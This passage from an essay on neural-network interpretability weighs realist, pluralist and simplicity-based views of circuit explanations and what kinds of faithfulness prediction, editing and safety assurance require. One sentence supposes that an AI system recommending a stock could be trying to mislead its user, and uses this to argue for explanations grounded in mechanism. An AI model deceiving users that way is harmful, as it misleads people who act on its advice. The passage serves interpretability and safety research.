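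Realists also face the problem that a complete and true description of the network is already available, because a researcher can list every calculation the network performs on an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this list the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the output it does for that input. But the list is far too long to help anyone understand the network. Realists therefore need one of the shorter descriptions to be uniquely correct, and the existence of the full list does not guarantee that.

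Pluralists accept several explanations of the same network. Two explanations can coexist if they answer different questions or leave out different details. Even explanations of the same facts can differ harmlessly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

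Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this view despite their realism. They hold that the best explanation depends on its purpose, since someone who wants to make a crude change to a model needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines pluralism with a strict standard of evidence. Researchers may design a test to suit their purpose, but which explanations have the lowest error on that test is an objective matter.

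Pluralism is less convincing when the explanations make different predictions about something nobody has tested. The two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, whereas {A} and {B} predict the same outputs on ordinary runs but different effects of setting A to 0. Reporting both circuits fairly summarizes the evidence from outputs, but at most one can correctly predict the effect of that edit.

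A third approach is to break ties by simplicity or other explanatory virtues, as scientists often do. Geiger and colleagues give a reason why this could work for networks. A short, general algorithm is an efficient solution to a hard learning problem, and there is evidence that both people and neural networks tend to learn compact solutions. A simple algorithm may therefore be more likely to match what a network learned and to predict what it does on new inputs.

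We may even prefer a simpler explanation that fits slightly less well. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two symbols are the same, except that it treats one pair of different symbols as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but one without it is simpler and lets us describe the wrong answer as an error caused by the network misrepresenting that pair.

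But simplicity often does not single out one explanation. It cannot distinguish {A} from {B}, because the two paths are symmetrical, and many incompatible circuits in the small enumerated networks were both faithful and minimal. Networks also only tend to learn simple solutions, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. Simplicity is a sensible guide to which hypothesis to test first, but that hypothesis still needs to be tested.

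Uniqueness therefore matters when tied explanations disagree about something a person intends to rely on. Two circuits that locate the behaviour in different components will lead to different decisions as soon as someone tries to edit the network, whereas two readings of a circuit that differ only in how they write the same logic formula may never do so.

### What different purposes require

Observational faithfulness on familiar inputs is enough to predict the model's outputs on those inputs. It does not matter if several circuits pass this test, as long as the sample is large enough and the comparison covers what the user needs to predict, such as the model's top answer or its full set of probabilities.

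An explanation used to edit a network has to be interventionally faithful for the planned edits. A circuit tested by setting components to their average values may not predict what happens when a developer deletes them. Removing a behaviour also requires knowing about backup components, even if those components contribute nothing to ordinary runs. An explanation of why one prompt led to a refusal and a similar prompt did not has to be counterfactually faithful for that pair.

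It is harder to be confident about untested inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an account of behaviour alone will always fall short because there are too many possible inputs. The account must omit some or group them together, and either way it gives little assurance about unusual ones. They compare relying on such an account to trusting an oracle because of its track record. If an AI system recommends a stock, the user may want reasons based on the business as well as evidence of past success, especially if the system could be trying to mislead them.

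A proof can give assurance without an account of the steps. The proofs by Hadad and colleagues guarantee that a circuit matches a network throughout a region of inputs, but they don't explain how the network classifies any image in that region. Such proofs can cover only small networks and regions. Beyond those, knowing the steps can give a reason to expect good performance, but only if the network uses the same steps on new inputs.

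An explanation meant to provide assurance needs tests on new kinds of inputs as well as tests that edit the network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who learns to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results, the same method should also work for arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness does so only within a limited domain. They also cite similar work on language models, in which locating causal variables with linear recodings helped to predict performance on variants of a task. For instance, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

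Further training changes a network's weights, so an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of every edit today may be wrong about the network after fine-tuning. Geiger and colleagues argue that to predict the effects of training, researchers also have to understand how the system learns.
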